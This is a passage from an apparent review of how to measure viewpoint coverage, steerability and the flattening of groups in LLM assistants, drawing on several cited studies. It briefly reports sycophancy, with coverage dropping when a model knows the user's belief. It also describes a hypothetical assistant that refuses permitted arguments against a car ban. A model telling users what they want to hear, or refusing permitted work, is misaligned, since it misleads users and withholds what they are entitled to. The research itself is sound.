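A more serious limit is that one two-sided question defines the groups, which can completely hide a third position. Everyone who wants abortion legal in all or most cases is on one side, and everyone who wants it illegal in all or most cases is on the other. This is still better than sorting people by party, since most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers across their four issues.

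Suppose that a reply argues for and against the hypothetical car ban without mentioning exemptions. It scores 0.80 with supporters of a full ban, 0.65 with opponents and 0.40 with people who want exemptions. If the survey asks only whether people support or oppose a ban, and everyone who wants exemptions picks "support", the supporters' average is

(50 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.40) / 80 = 0.65

This equals the opponents' score, so the reply looks perfectly balanced even though three people in ten dislike it. The definition works for more than two groups, and a survey with all three options would reveal the problem, but the tester first has to know about the third group.

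### Finding the views before counting them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, grouped participants by their own answers. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60, so about 60 people answered each one. Fifteen questions were political, and the rest were about subjects such as religion, family and work.

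Participants first wrote a short answer, then read replies from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Finally, they voted on at least ten answers by other participants. A clustering program grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. The groups seem to reflect real differences, because people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

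A reply covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". The score for one question, which the researchers then average over all the questions, is

coverage = number of views the reply covers / number of views found

Weighted coverage counts each view in proportion to the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, for example, the program found six views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, so its coverage was 0.33 and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

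The table shows the models' average scores after an adjustment for differences between questions.

| Model | Coverage, all questions | Weighted coverage, all questions | Coverage, political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
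| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

DeepSeek V3 had the highest coverage of the eight models overall but the lowest on political questions. If a view counted as covered when any of the models included it, coverage would rise to only 0.69, so using several assistants would still leave gaps.

Much of the models' shortfall in coverage comes from majorities who didn't feel well represented, so it doesn't mean that the models leave out 60% of what people think. A reply that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted coverage of 0.52, which is higher than seven of the eight models scored. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

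The threshold may also be too strict for balanced replies. In Stray and colleagues' study, balanced replies had an average approval rating of about 0.68, or 3.7 on a five-point scale. Approval is not the same as representation, but a reply that every group rated 3.7 for representation would count as covering no views and score zero. It would pass at 3.6, the lowest threshold that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried. They found that changing the threshold left the same three models at the top, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

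On the political questions, models that people had judged more neutral in an earlier study tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. That explanation is plausible, but a correlation of this size among only seven models could easily be due to chance.

### When one person counts as a view

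The clustering program could treat a single participant as a group. For each question, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried minimum group sizes of one, three and five and kept the settings that best separated the groups. This greatly affects the scores.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four views on diversity programmes, for a score of 0.25. Its weighted coverage was 0.017, meaning about one participant in 60 held that view. On gay conversion therapy, Claude covered two of 13 views, for a score of 0.15, but 82% of participants held those two views. The remaining 18% held the other 11 views, with about one person per view.

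A view with one supporter in a small sample might be a minority position that thousands of people share, or it might come from a careless vote, and a tester can't tell which from the data. The tester should therefore set a minimum group size in advance and report coverage both with and without weighting. If the unweighted score is low but the weighted score is high, the reply missed small groups, which is a reason to recruit more people before concluding that the model is at fault. A larger sample also reduces the risk of missing a view altogether. A random sample of 60 people would miss a position held by 1% of the population more than half the time, and a coverage score only measures views that are on the list.

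### Pairing coverage with validity

An assistant can raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a second measure:

validity = number of stated views that people hold / number of views stated

The table applies both measures to four hypothetical replies about the car ban.

| What the reply sets out | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
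|---|---|---|---|
| Only the case for a full ban | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The cases for and against | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1 |
| All three positions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, plus two that nobody holds | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The same calculation can distinguish two assistants that looked identical when a tester sorted their replies. Suppose each gives 70 balanced replies, 20 refusals and 10 replies for the ban. If the first assistant's balanced replies include all three positions, its average coverage is (70 × 1 + 10 × 0.33) / 100, or 0.73. If the second assistant's balanced replies argue only for and against, its average is 0.50, and none of its 100 replies mentions exemptions. A "both sides" policy that drops a view as a side effect would likely produce the second result.

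Validity is hard to measure. A view missing from the survey may still have supporters, so a low score can mean that the survey was incomplete. Measuring validity also requires deciding when two sentences express the same position. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models do this badly and overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. A model acting as judge may therefore count more positions in a reply than it contains.

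Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. Its rankings mostly agreed with people's, but it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's political coverage at 0.33, compared with 0.23 from people's ratings. Using this method on three newer models, they estimated coverage of 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. Even the gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro isn't much larger than the error on Claude, so people who hold the views should confirm any result that matters.

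A tester should also measure coverage after the user has stated an opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) measured coverage by splitting people's comments into separate claims and counting how many a model's reply included. Coverage fell when the model had information about the user's belief. A policy of giving everyone the same balanced answer wouldn't cause that drop. Nor would a loss of minority views, since the model includes the missing claims when it doesn't have that information. The likelier cause is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

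### Training a model to cover more views

Reward training usually narrows a model's answers, but it can widen them if it rewards coverage of views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models with a reward of up to 1.5 for including the views on a reference list, up to 0.3 for keeping the stated views distinct, and a small amount for correct formatting.

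On their own test, which measures how closely a reply's content matches the reference views, the untrained Qwen3 8B scored 21.0, or 27.3 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without being asked. The improvement was smaller on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions, with a model as the judge. The trained model's coverage was 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the untrained model with explicit instructions. GPT-5.4 reached 0.441 with instructions alone.

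So reward training doesn't have to produce low coverage. The experiment can't show whether the model already contained the views, because Fu and colleagues first trained it on example replies from a larger model, and those replies may have introduced them. The reference views were also machine-generated, although people had reviewed them, so the trained model may be better at reproducing another model's predictions of what people think.

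The reward also doesn't measure validity. A reply about the car ban could add two positions that nobody holds to the three real ones without lowering its reward, as long as all five were distinct. The reward for distinctness does prevent a simpler way of inflating the score. Without it, one model's replies kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as padding to raise coverage.

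### The charge of false balance

Including more views in a reply raises its coverage, but one objection is that some views don't deserve the space. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study seldom complained about this. They gave very low ratings to 4% of balanced replies, and objected to false balance in about one in ten of their comments on those replies. That is 0.4% of all balanced replies, about the same as for default replies. But the researchers chose disputes about values with two large sides, where the objection is weakest.

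Researchers disagree about which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. The second condition allows a false answer if enough people believe it. Stray and colleagues also favour choosing views by how many people hold them rather than by their merits. They suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation, under which a reply with room for k positions must represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population.

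If a reply has room for three positions on the car ban, a group needs 33% of the population to be guaranteed a place, so neither the 30% who want exemptions nor the 20% who oppose any ban would be guaranteed one. If it has room for five, the threshold drops to 20% and both groups qualify. The rule is clear and doesn't require judging which ideas are respectable, but the developer still decides which groups are guaranteed a place by choosing how many positions a reply can hold.

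Others worry that repeating a dangerous idea will spread it. Stray and colleagues answer that an idea with enough supporters to cause a public controversy is no longer fringe, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy. They would still make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence. Only experiments on users can show how much a balanced reply changes anyone's mind.

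People also disagree about whether each view should get equal space or space in proportion to its support. Stray and colleagues defend equal treatment by citing Rawls's argument that people should choose fair rules without knowing which side they will be on. They give two replies to the objection that neutrality helps the stronger side: the weaker side is often the smaller one, which gains from equal treatment, and the two sides often dispute which of them is weaker. The first reply doesn't apply when the weaker side is the majority.

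Equal space has a more practical flaw, because each view's share depends on how someone divides up the views. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without anyone changing their mind. If a reply covers three positions on cars and one is a full ban, the case for a ban gets a third of the space. If the reply splits that position into "ban cars for cleaner air" and "ban cars for safer streets", the case for a ban gets half.

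Proportional space avoids that problem, since supporters of a full ban get 50% of the space however many reasons they have. But in a 150-word reply, a view that 5% of people hold would get seven or eight words, which is too few for an argument. The shares also depend on whether the tester surveys the city's residents or everyone who drives in. It seems better to give each position enough room for its main argument and say how many people hold it, so readers don't have to guess a view's popularity from how much space it gets.

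The charge of false balance is strongest when a dispute is about facts. People who believe something false may give a low rating to a reply that corrects them, so a developer that trained for equal approval could reward evasion. Stray and colleagues expect the opposite, because each side should object to misleading arguments from the other, but they leave this for future work. Their expectation looks optimistic, because they also cite research in which people with strong opinions saw even-handed news coverage as biased against them.

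Their better argument is that most real controversies also involve values, and that people often disagree about which sources to trust. That justifies including each side's concerns, but it doesn't turn a factual claim into a matter of opinion. If opponents of the car ban say it would ruin local shops, a good reply includes both their concern for shopkeepers and what happened to trade in cities that have tried a ban. A tester should count the concern towards coverage and check the claim about trade against the evidence, so a reply that includes the concern but corrects the claim should lose no marks for coverage.

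## Testing whether the model can still argue a view it does not volunteer

An assistant that never mentions the case against the hypothetical car ban may still be able to make that case when a user asks, which means it has only omitted the view. If no ordinary request gets it to make the case, it has lost the view. Assistants of both kinds could get the same survey and coverage scores, because those scores come from default answers, so a tester has to ask for the view to tell them apart.

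### Asking for a view, and asking which answer expresses it

Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of requests about the car ban. Each pair covers one aspect, such as deliveries, air quality or access for disabled residents, and asks once for the case in favour and once for the case against. A third set of requests could ask for the case for a ban with exemptions. People who hold each view judge whether the replies state it faithfully. In this hypothetical example, 98 of the 100 replies for the ban pass, as do 60 of the 100 against it.

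That gap is too large to be chance, but it has at least two possible causes. The assistant may not know what opponents of the ban would say, or it may know and not comply. A recognition question helps to tell which is the case. In a new conversation, the tester describes the opponents' view, shows two short answers about the same aspect of the ban and asks which one expresses that view. The question doesn't ask for the assistant's opinion or an argument, so a policy against taking sides gives the assistant no reason to fail. The tester also swaps the order of the answers and repeats the question for the supporters' view, so an assistant that always picks the same answer can't pass.

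A failed trial counts as "cannot" if the assistant also fails the recognition question, and as "will not" if it passes. The table shows three hypothetical results.

| Hypothetical assistant | Recognition passed, 40 failed trials | Recognition passed, 60 successful trials | Likely explanation for the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 58 | It will not argue against the ban |
| B | 5 | 57 | It cannot |
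| C | 20 | 30 | Something other than recognition |

Assistant C passes half of the recognition questions whether or not it managed to argue the view, so its recognition score doesn't help explain why it failed. We can see this only by asking the questions for the successful trials too.

For assistant A, the tester should compare the 40 failed replies with the developer's policy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic prohibits arguments against a car ban, so refusing to write them would depart from either company's policy. The user gets no argument from either A or B, but A's developer may only need to change when the assistant complies, while B's developer has to restore the assistant's ability to make the argument.

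### What one-sided training does

Dierking and colleagues used this pair of tests to find out what post-training takes away. They needed questions with two opposite answers that are both reasonable, and found them in CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six value dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede:

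- accepting authority or questioning it
- individual choice or obligations to the group
- predictability or flexibility
- competition or care and quality of life
- future benefits or past and present commitments
- enjoyment or restraint

The researchers trained separate copies of a model toward each end of each dimension, making 12 copies for each set-up. They trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini on example answers. They also trained Llama with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using preference labels they assigned themselves. For GPT-4.1 mini, they also used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. All training used multiple-choice questions. For testing, they held back every question about work or family and a third of the others.

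A model counted as steerable on a question only if it chose the matching answer when told to follow each of the two sides' principles. It counted as recognising the views only if it could identify which answer matched each principle. The table shows the averages for Llama on the held-back questions. The last column shows ratings of how well free-form answers followed an instruction to take a side, where 7 means the answer followed it fully and 4 means the answer ignored it.

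| Llama 3.1 | Default answer takes the trained side | Steerable | Recognises both views | Free-form steering, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50% | 88% | 76% | 6.28 |
| After training on one side's answers | 100% | 0.9% | 11% | 5.85 |
| After further training on recognition only | 90% | 95% | 94% | 6.63 |

(The 50% is an average over copies trained in opposite directions, so it doesn't mean that the original model was neutral.)

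Within a small fraction of the first pass through the training examples, all three models by default gave the trained side's answer to nearly every held-back question. Their steerability continued to fall after that. Llama's was still 27% after 48 training steps and had dropped to 0.7% after 1,314. The effects also spread to subjects left out of the training. On questions about work and family, the final default was 99% one-sided and steerability was 1%.

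A large minority of raters did little to keep its view in the model's default answers. When the researchers assigned a quarter of the preference labels to the minority view, the reward model still favoured the majority's answer on most questions. At the strongest reward pressure, the default answers were 93% one-sided, about the same as with unanimous labels. They were 70% one-sided when the labels were split 55/45.

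By this test, most of the steering failures were "cannot" failures, and only a small share were "will not" failures. The researchers then trained the final Llama copies on recognition questions alone, without any instructions to take a side. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% after a small number of steps, while most copies kept their one-sided default.

A survey would hardly have detected the repair, since the default only went from 100% to 90% one-sided. But the model almost never took the other side when told to before the repair, and nearly always did afterwards. In the preference-optimisation runs, which involved no repair, the default collapsed at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% under the weakest reward pressure and fell below 25% under the strongest. A narrow default therefore can't show whether a model has lost the other view.

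### How literally to take "cannot"

"Cannot" is too strong a word for much of what happened to Llama. It passed 11% of the recognition questions. A model that guessed would pass about a quarter, because it has to be right about both sides, so Llama was evidently not guessing. In the steering test, the trained models picked their own side's answer whichever side the prompt named, and Llama may have done the same in the recognition test.

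The free-form answers support this milder reading. After 1,314 steps, Llama almost never chose the other side's option when told to. But when it had to argue for that side in its own words, its answers still leaned that way, averaging 4.89 on the seven-point scale. This was down from 6.28, and many users would find the arguments half-hearted, but Llama had not completely lost the ability. GPT-4.1 mini could argue the other side well through most of its training and got worse only near the end.

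The speed of the repair also suggests that the views were still in the model. Recognition training restored steerability even on work and family, which it never covered. Dierking and colleagues don't claim to have proved that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. Their recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice on a closely related task.

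A smaller experiment with real opinion surveys makes the causal story look weaker still. Dierking and colleagues used 719 Pew questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before training, the model was steerable on 46% of the held-back questions but recognised both views on only 13%. Training on only one group's answers lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%. Recognition training then brought both to about 65%. Because the model could often follow a view it had apparently failed to recognise, a failed recognition question doesn't prove that the view is gone.

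The multiple-choice scores are also less reliable because many of the trained models put little probability on either answer letter. This doesn't explain the main result, since steerability was at most 0.9% even in the six Llama copies that put at least 80% of their probability on the letters. The problem matters more for the reinforcement-learning runs. In those runs' free-form answers, the models trained under the weakest reward pressure were the least steerable, which complicates the idea that more pressure does more damage.

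The larger limit is that no company trains an assistant the way Dierking and colleagues trained their models. They pushed each model toward one side of one dimension and did nothing else, whereas commercial post-training has many aims and includes practice at following many kinds of instructions. They also didn't train any model to give balanced answers. Their experiment therefore shows that post-training can damage a model's ability to take up a view, but not whether a policy of neutrality does so.

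### What ordinary post-training costs

There is some evidence of a similar drawback in released models. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. It defined in-context steerability more broadly, as the ability to use new information in a prompt to override what the model would otherwise predict. In a typical task, the model is given some of one person's answers to the World Values Survey and has to predict the next one. The researchers built more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources and recorded how often the model's top answer was right and how much probability it gave to the actual answer.

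Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. But on eight ordinary tests of ability, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the models had not become worse at learning from examples in general.

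The World Values Survey results for Gemma show the kind of damage. Loss measures how little probability the model assigned to the real answers, so lower is better. Calibration error measures how far the model's confidence was from its accuracy.

| Gemma 3 12B, predicting one person's answers | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| Post-trained model | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
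| After Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |

Accuracy barely changed, but the loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. A model would get a loss of 1.50 if it gave the real answer a probability of 22% every time, and a loss of 4.10 if it gave it less than 2%. The post-trained model was almost as good at picking the most likely answer, but it had become far too confident in that answer. This is a milder problem than failing to recognise a view, though it could still hurt users whose opinions are unusual for people like them.

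The researchers' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on a description of a task followed by many example outputs in random order. Because the examples differ, the model does best by spreading its probability as widely as the examples vary. On tasks from sources it hadn't seen, the tuned model had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. It also matched human answer distributions at least as well as the base model did in 20 of 21 comparisons.

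Spectrum Tuning normally starts from the base model, so it mostly avoids the damage done by post-training. Sorensen and colleagues also tried starting from the post-trained model, which is a better test of whether the ability had survived. That model's average loss on the multiple-choice tasks was 2.62 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned model before tuning and 1.08 times afterwards. As with recognition training, a modest amount of further training undid most of the damage.

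A company couldn't simply replace its assistant with one of these models. They generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on tests of general ability, and they often failed to follow precise requests such as a limit of five words. The main steerability tests also measured how well a model predicts what people will say, which is easier to score than how well it argues for their views.

### What current assistants can do on request

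The evidence on commercial assistants is fairly reassuring about the main political positions but less so about unusual combinations of them. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in May 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model was given a political persona in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the conversation begins, and then rated its agreement with 70 statements. The 12 personas ranged from moderate to radical in four directions: economically left, economically right, libertarian and authoritarian.

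The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93% in their social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. The persona's share is high partly because the researchers chose personas from across the spectrum, but if one model had kept the same positions under every persona, the choice of model would have accounted for more. The models picked the neutral option 38% of the time without a persona and 2% of the time as a radical economic leftist. If neutrality is deliberate, it should apply by default and give way to an instruction, as it did here.

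When Bućan and colleagues asked seven models to portray someone economically left-wing and socially traditional, or right-wing and progressive, all seven ended up further from the target than they did with more familiar combinations. In a similar test that paired economics with views on state authority, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed close to their usual positions. The questionnaire may partly explain these results, since its statements can tie the two subjects together. If the models can't express these combinations, the problem is more serious than a slanted default, which a business can change with an instruction.

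Choosing "strongly agree" is much easier than making a case, and most users never see or write the system prompt. A low refusal rate isn't conclusive either. Bućan and colleagues cite work by Shariar Kabir suggesting that political refusals often come from gaps in ability and not from safety rules, so some failures that look like unwillingness may be inability.

Wu and Bodhwani make a more basic objection, that movement is not fidelity. A model can move a long way from its default without arriving at what the group believes. For a group with survey data, they propose to calculate

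improvement = distance of the default answers from the group's − distance of the steered answers from the group's

Suppose that 20% of hypothetical shopkeepers support the car ban, 30% want exemptions and 50% oppose it. The hypothetical assistant's default split of 97%, 2% and 1% is at a total variation distance of 0.77 from theirs. When told to answer as a shopkeeper, it opposes the ban 95% of the time and chooses exemptions the other 5%, which reduces the distance to 0.45. That is a decent improvement, but only 5% of its answers represent the half of shopkeepers who don't oppose the ban outright. Grief-Albert and colleagues found this kind of overshoot in real models. When post-trained models answered as members of different groups, the differences between the groups were about twice as large as in the survey. With base models, they were about 70% of their real size.

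Wu and Bodhwani also want steering to keep working when the wording changes, and not to affect answers to questions on which a group thinks like everyone else. Steering that works for one view may not work for another. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested 32 values and reports that how far a prompt could move a model depended on both the model and the value.

The people who hold a view are the best judges of written arguments for it. By that standard, GPT-5.4 did well in the balanced-approval study by Stray and colleagues. Its default replies pleased liberals more, but each side approved of the arguments it wrote for that side's views. The model therefore seems to have left out some things conservatives wanted to hear that it was still able to say.

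### Knowing the numbers without voicing the view

Deployed models can often state how opinion divides even when their own answers don't vary, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* showed for GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier called this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". It seems hard to reconcile with Llama's failure to recognise a view after one-sided training, because a model that can still report after post-training that a fifth of the public opposes the car ban would presumably also be able to tell what that fifth thinks.

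Part of the explanation is that a model can learn the 20% figure from a newspaper report on a poll without learning any of the reasons behind it. The models were also trained very differently. Llama was trained only on one side's answers, while a commercial assistant is trained to answer factual questions accurately, including questions about polls.

Newer studies suggest that the two abilities depend on separate parts of training. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared the opinion distributions that six models described with the probabilities the models themselves assigned to the answers. On a large fraction of questions, the most popular answer differed between the two. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described human answers better than they simulated them, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do the opposite. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second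 at simulating and last at describing.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training may turn the many voices of a base model into a single character, the helpful assistant. This character answers a question about percentages well because the question is factual. When it has to speak as a car-ban opponent, it gives an assistant's impression of one, and all its impressions sound alike. The researchers also offer a simpler explanation, that post-training makes all outputs less varied, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

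Running all the tests on the same model, with the same questions, before and after each stage of post-training would settle the question. None of these studies did that. For instance, one could ask the Llama copies with a one-sided default what share of the public holds the other view. If they still gave a good estimate, the training would have changed how the model answers without changing its knowledge of public opinion. An estimate of 1% would mean that the training had damaged that knowledge too. Anyone with access to a commercial assistant can easily run the reverse test by picking views whose popularity it estimates well and checking whether it can recognise and argue them.

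### Whether a view on request is enough

A developer can defend a narrow default by pointing out that the other views are available to anyone who asks. This is a good defence up to a point, because no reply has room for every view and the assistant needs some default. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches as soon as it learns that the user is vegan, so the user gets what she wanted after one extra message.

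The example works because a vegan knows that she is one. A shopkeeper who opposes the car ban likewise knows his view and can ask for help with his objection. But a resident who has never thought about the ban may not know that a city could ban most cars and exempt disabled drivers and delivery vans. If she doesn't, she has no reason to ask for the case for exemptions, so she won't hear it from an assistant that could argue it well but doesn't volunteer it.

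A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. For any view,

share of users who see it = d + (1 − d) × a × s

where d is the share of default replies that include the view, a is the share of the remaining users who ask for it, and s is how often the assistant then states it faithfully. Suppose that the hypothetical assistant never volunteers the case against the ban, that 2% of users ask for it, and that the assistant succeeds 60% of the time. Then 1.2% of users see it. Raising the success rate to 98% brings this to about 2%, whereas including the view in 70% of default replies brings it to about 70%. Steerability matters a great deal to the few who ask and almost not at all to everybody else.

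An assistant may also take on a political viewpoint that the user didn't ask for. The same steerability that lets a shopkeeper get his argument lets a business set a default viewpoint for all its users in the system prompt. Bućan and colleagues point out that an assistant may also build up a profile from a user's past conversations that nobody consciously wrote. In either case, users may get a slant that they can't see or contest.

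An assistant's ability to argue a view on request is therefore reasonable evidence that the view isn't lost, but poor evidence that it is present in public discussion. The omission is easy to fix, because a sentence saying that some people want a ban with exemptions, and why, is enough to let a user ask for more. A tester can count a view as signposted if the default reply names it clearly enough for a newcomer to request it, and then test whether the assistant argues it when asked.

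### Setting the default mix of views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way for developers to control the default directly, which they call stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target to the usual reward and the usual penalty for leaving the starting model. In theory, the best solution sets each view's share in proportion to

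(share under ordinary reward training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

Here β is the reward pressure, as before, and a smaller η means the developer enforces the target more strictly. Enforcing the target changes only the mix of views. Replies that express the same view keep the relative probabilities that reward training would have given them.

In the earlier hypothetical calculation with two views, reward pressure of β = 10 reduced opposition to the car ban from 40% of answers to less than 0.5%. With a target of 50/50 and η = 1, α is 10/11 and 38% of answers oppose the ban. This share stays at about 38% however strong the reward pressure becomes, because the penalty limits the effect of a small reward gap.

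In the practical version, a judge model decides which prompts touch on the chosen dimension, then rates each reply on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Replies get a bonus if their position has recently been rarer than the target and a penalty if it has been more common. The researchers tried this twice on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. In the first run, the default on the rewarded dimension went from 43% to 97% one-sided, while the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, that divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The same judge rated replies during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect how that judge rates replies. The researchers call the evaluation preliminary.

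A more serious problem is that the target applies to all the relevant prompts pooled, so a model could meet a 50/50 target by always supporting the car ban and always opposing a congestion charge. Dierking and colleagues think pooling is arguably more natural, because a separate target for each prompt would make the model change its position when someone repeats a question. But the resident who asks only about the car ban would still hear the same side every time. Matching the target also doesn't guarantee that the model can argue either view when asked.

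The targets in both runs also gave no weight to the middle of the scale, where the judge puts neutral and balanced replies. In the second run, much of the improvement came from reducing such replies from 24% to 14%. These targets suit a developer that wants a model to simulate a divided public. A developer that wants each user to learn about all three positions on the car ban would need a target that gives most of its weight to replies that include all three, and a measure that tracks each position instead of a scale with two ends.

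## Looking for disagreement within groups

A model that gives the right mix of views overall may still assign them to the wrong people. It can match the public's answers, and even the average answer of each group, while leaving out everyone who disagrees with their own group. This matters when someone asks a model what drivers or Catholics think, or has it answer a survey in place of real people.

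### How much disagreement lies inside groups

In the hypothetical car survey, 80% of people favour some form of ban, counting those who want exemptions. Suppose drivers and non-drivers are equally numerous, and 65% of drivers and 95% of non-drivers are in favour. Seven in eight opponents are then drivers, even though most drivers favour a ban.

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the variance in a group where a share p says yes is p(1 − p), and

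total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the groups' averages

The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 among drivers and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 among non-drivers. The average of the two is 0.1375, so 86% of the total variance lies within the groups and 14% comes from the difference between them.

A model that gives each person the majority answer of their group, drivers or non-drivers, removes all of the variance within the groups. In this case it also removes the gap between the groups, because both majorities say yes. If the question used a scale from 0 to 1, a model could remove the dissenting answers without changing either group's average, by assigning 0.65 to every driver and 0.95 to every non-driver.

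| Hypothetical answers | Drivers in favour | Non-drivers in favour | Everyone | Variance within groups | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 65% | 95% | 80% | 0.14 | 30 |
| Model that gives majority answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Model that exaggerates the gap | 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.12 | 40 |
| Model that shrinks the gap | 79% | 81% | 80% | 0.16 | 2 |
| Model that reverses the gap | 95% | 65% | 80% | 0.14 | −30 |

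The last three models match the public's overall answer exactly, so comparing them with the whole city would reveal no problem. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme hypothetical case, in which 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, and the model swaps the two figures. The total variation distance between the model's answers and the public's is zero overall but 0.6 within each group.

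Researchers use the word "flattening" both for too little variation within a group and for gaps between groups that are too small. Here it means only too little variation within a group. A model can have one problem without the other. The hypothetical model that shrinks the gap between groups, for example, has slightly more variation within them than real people do. A tester should report the variation within groups and the gap between them as separate results.

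### How outsiders imagine a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States with answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all run in mid-2023. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The questions included what it is like to be, for example, a woman in America, and what the respondent thinks about immigration. The study collected 100 answers per identity from each source.

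The researchers call it misportrayal when a model's answers resemble the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. For the question about what life is like, they compared the answers of four models using six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. On the political questions, misportrayal was again common for the first two groups but less so for white people. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision on immigration, it described perspectives "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

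A likely reason is that writers seldom state their own identity, so the words "a blind person" mostly appear in text about blind people, much of it by sighted authors. Prompting with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" usually moved the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, which supports this explanation.

All four models also understated the variety within groups on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible answer categories in 100 answers. One of the open models gave answers that were too uniform even though its training data had been stripped of moralising replies, so a cautious policy can't be the whole cause. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the uniformity to the basic training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text. This is doubtful, because a base model does best on that objective by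 producing each continuation as often as it really occurs. Post-training is a more likely cause, and all four models had gone through some form of it.

These models are old, and the comparison of answer categories isn't quite even because people categorised their own answers, while GPT-3.5 categorised the models' answers. But the other measures of variety, which used the text itself, gave much the same result.

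### Flattened groups and exaggerated gaps

Flattening persists in newer models. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of 1,000 real respondents. In one condition, the model received a profile listing details such as the person's age, education and occupation. In another, it received a conversation of up to five turns in which a simulated user with that profile asked for career or investment advice. Each value in the table is the models' figure divided by the real one, so 1 means a perfect match.

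| Model | Spread within groups: profile | Spread within groups: conversation | Gaps between groups: profile | Gaps between groups: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
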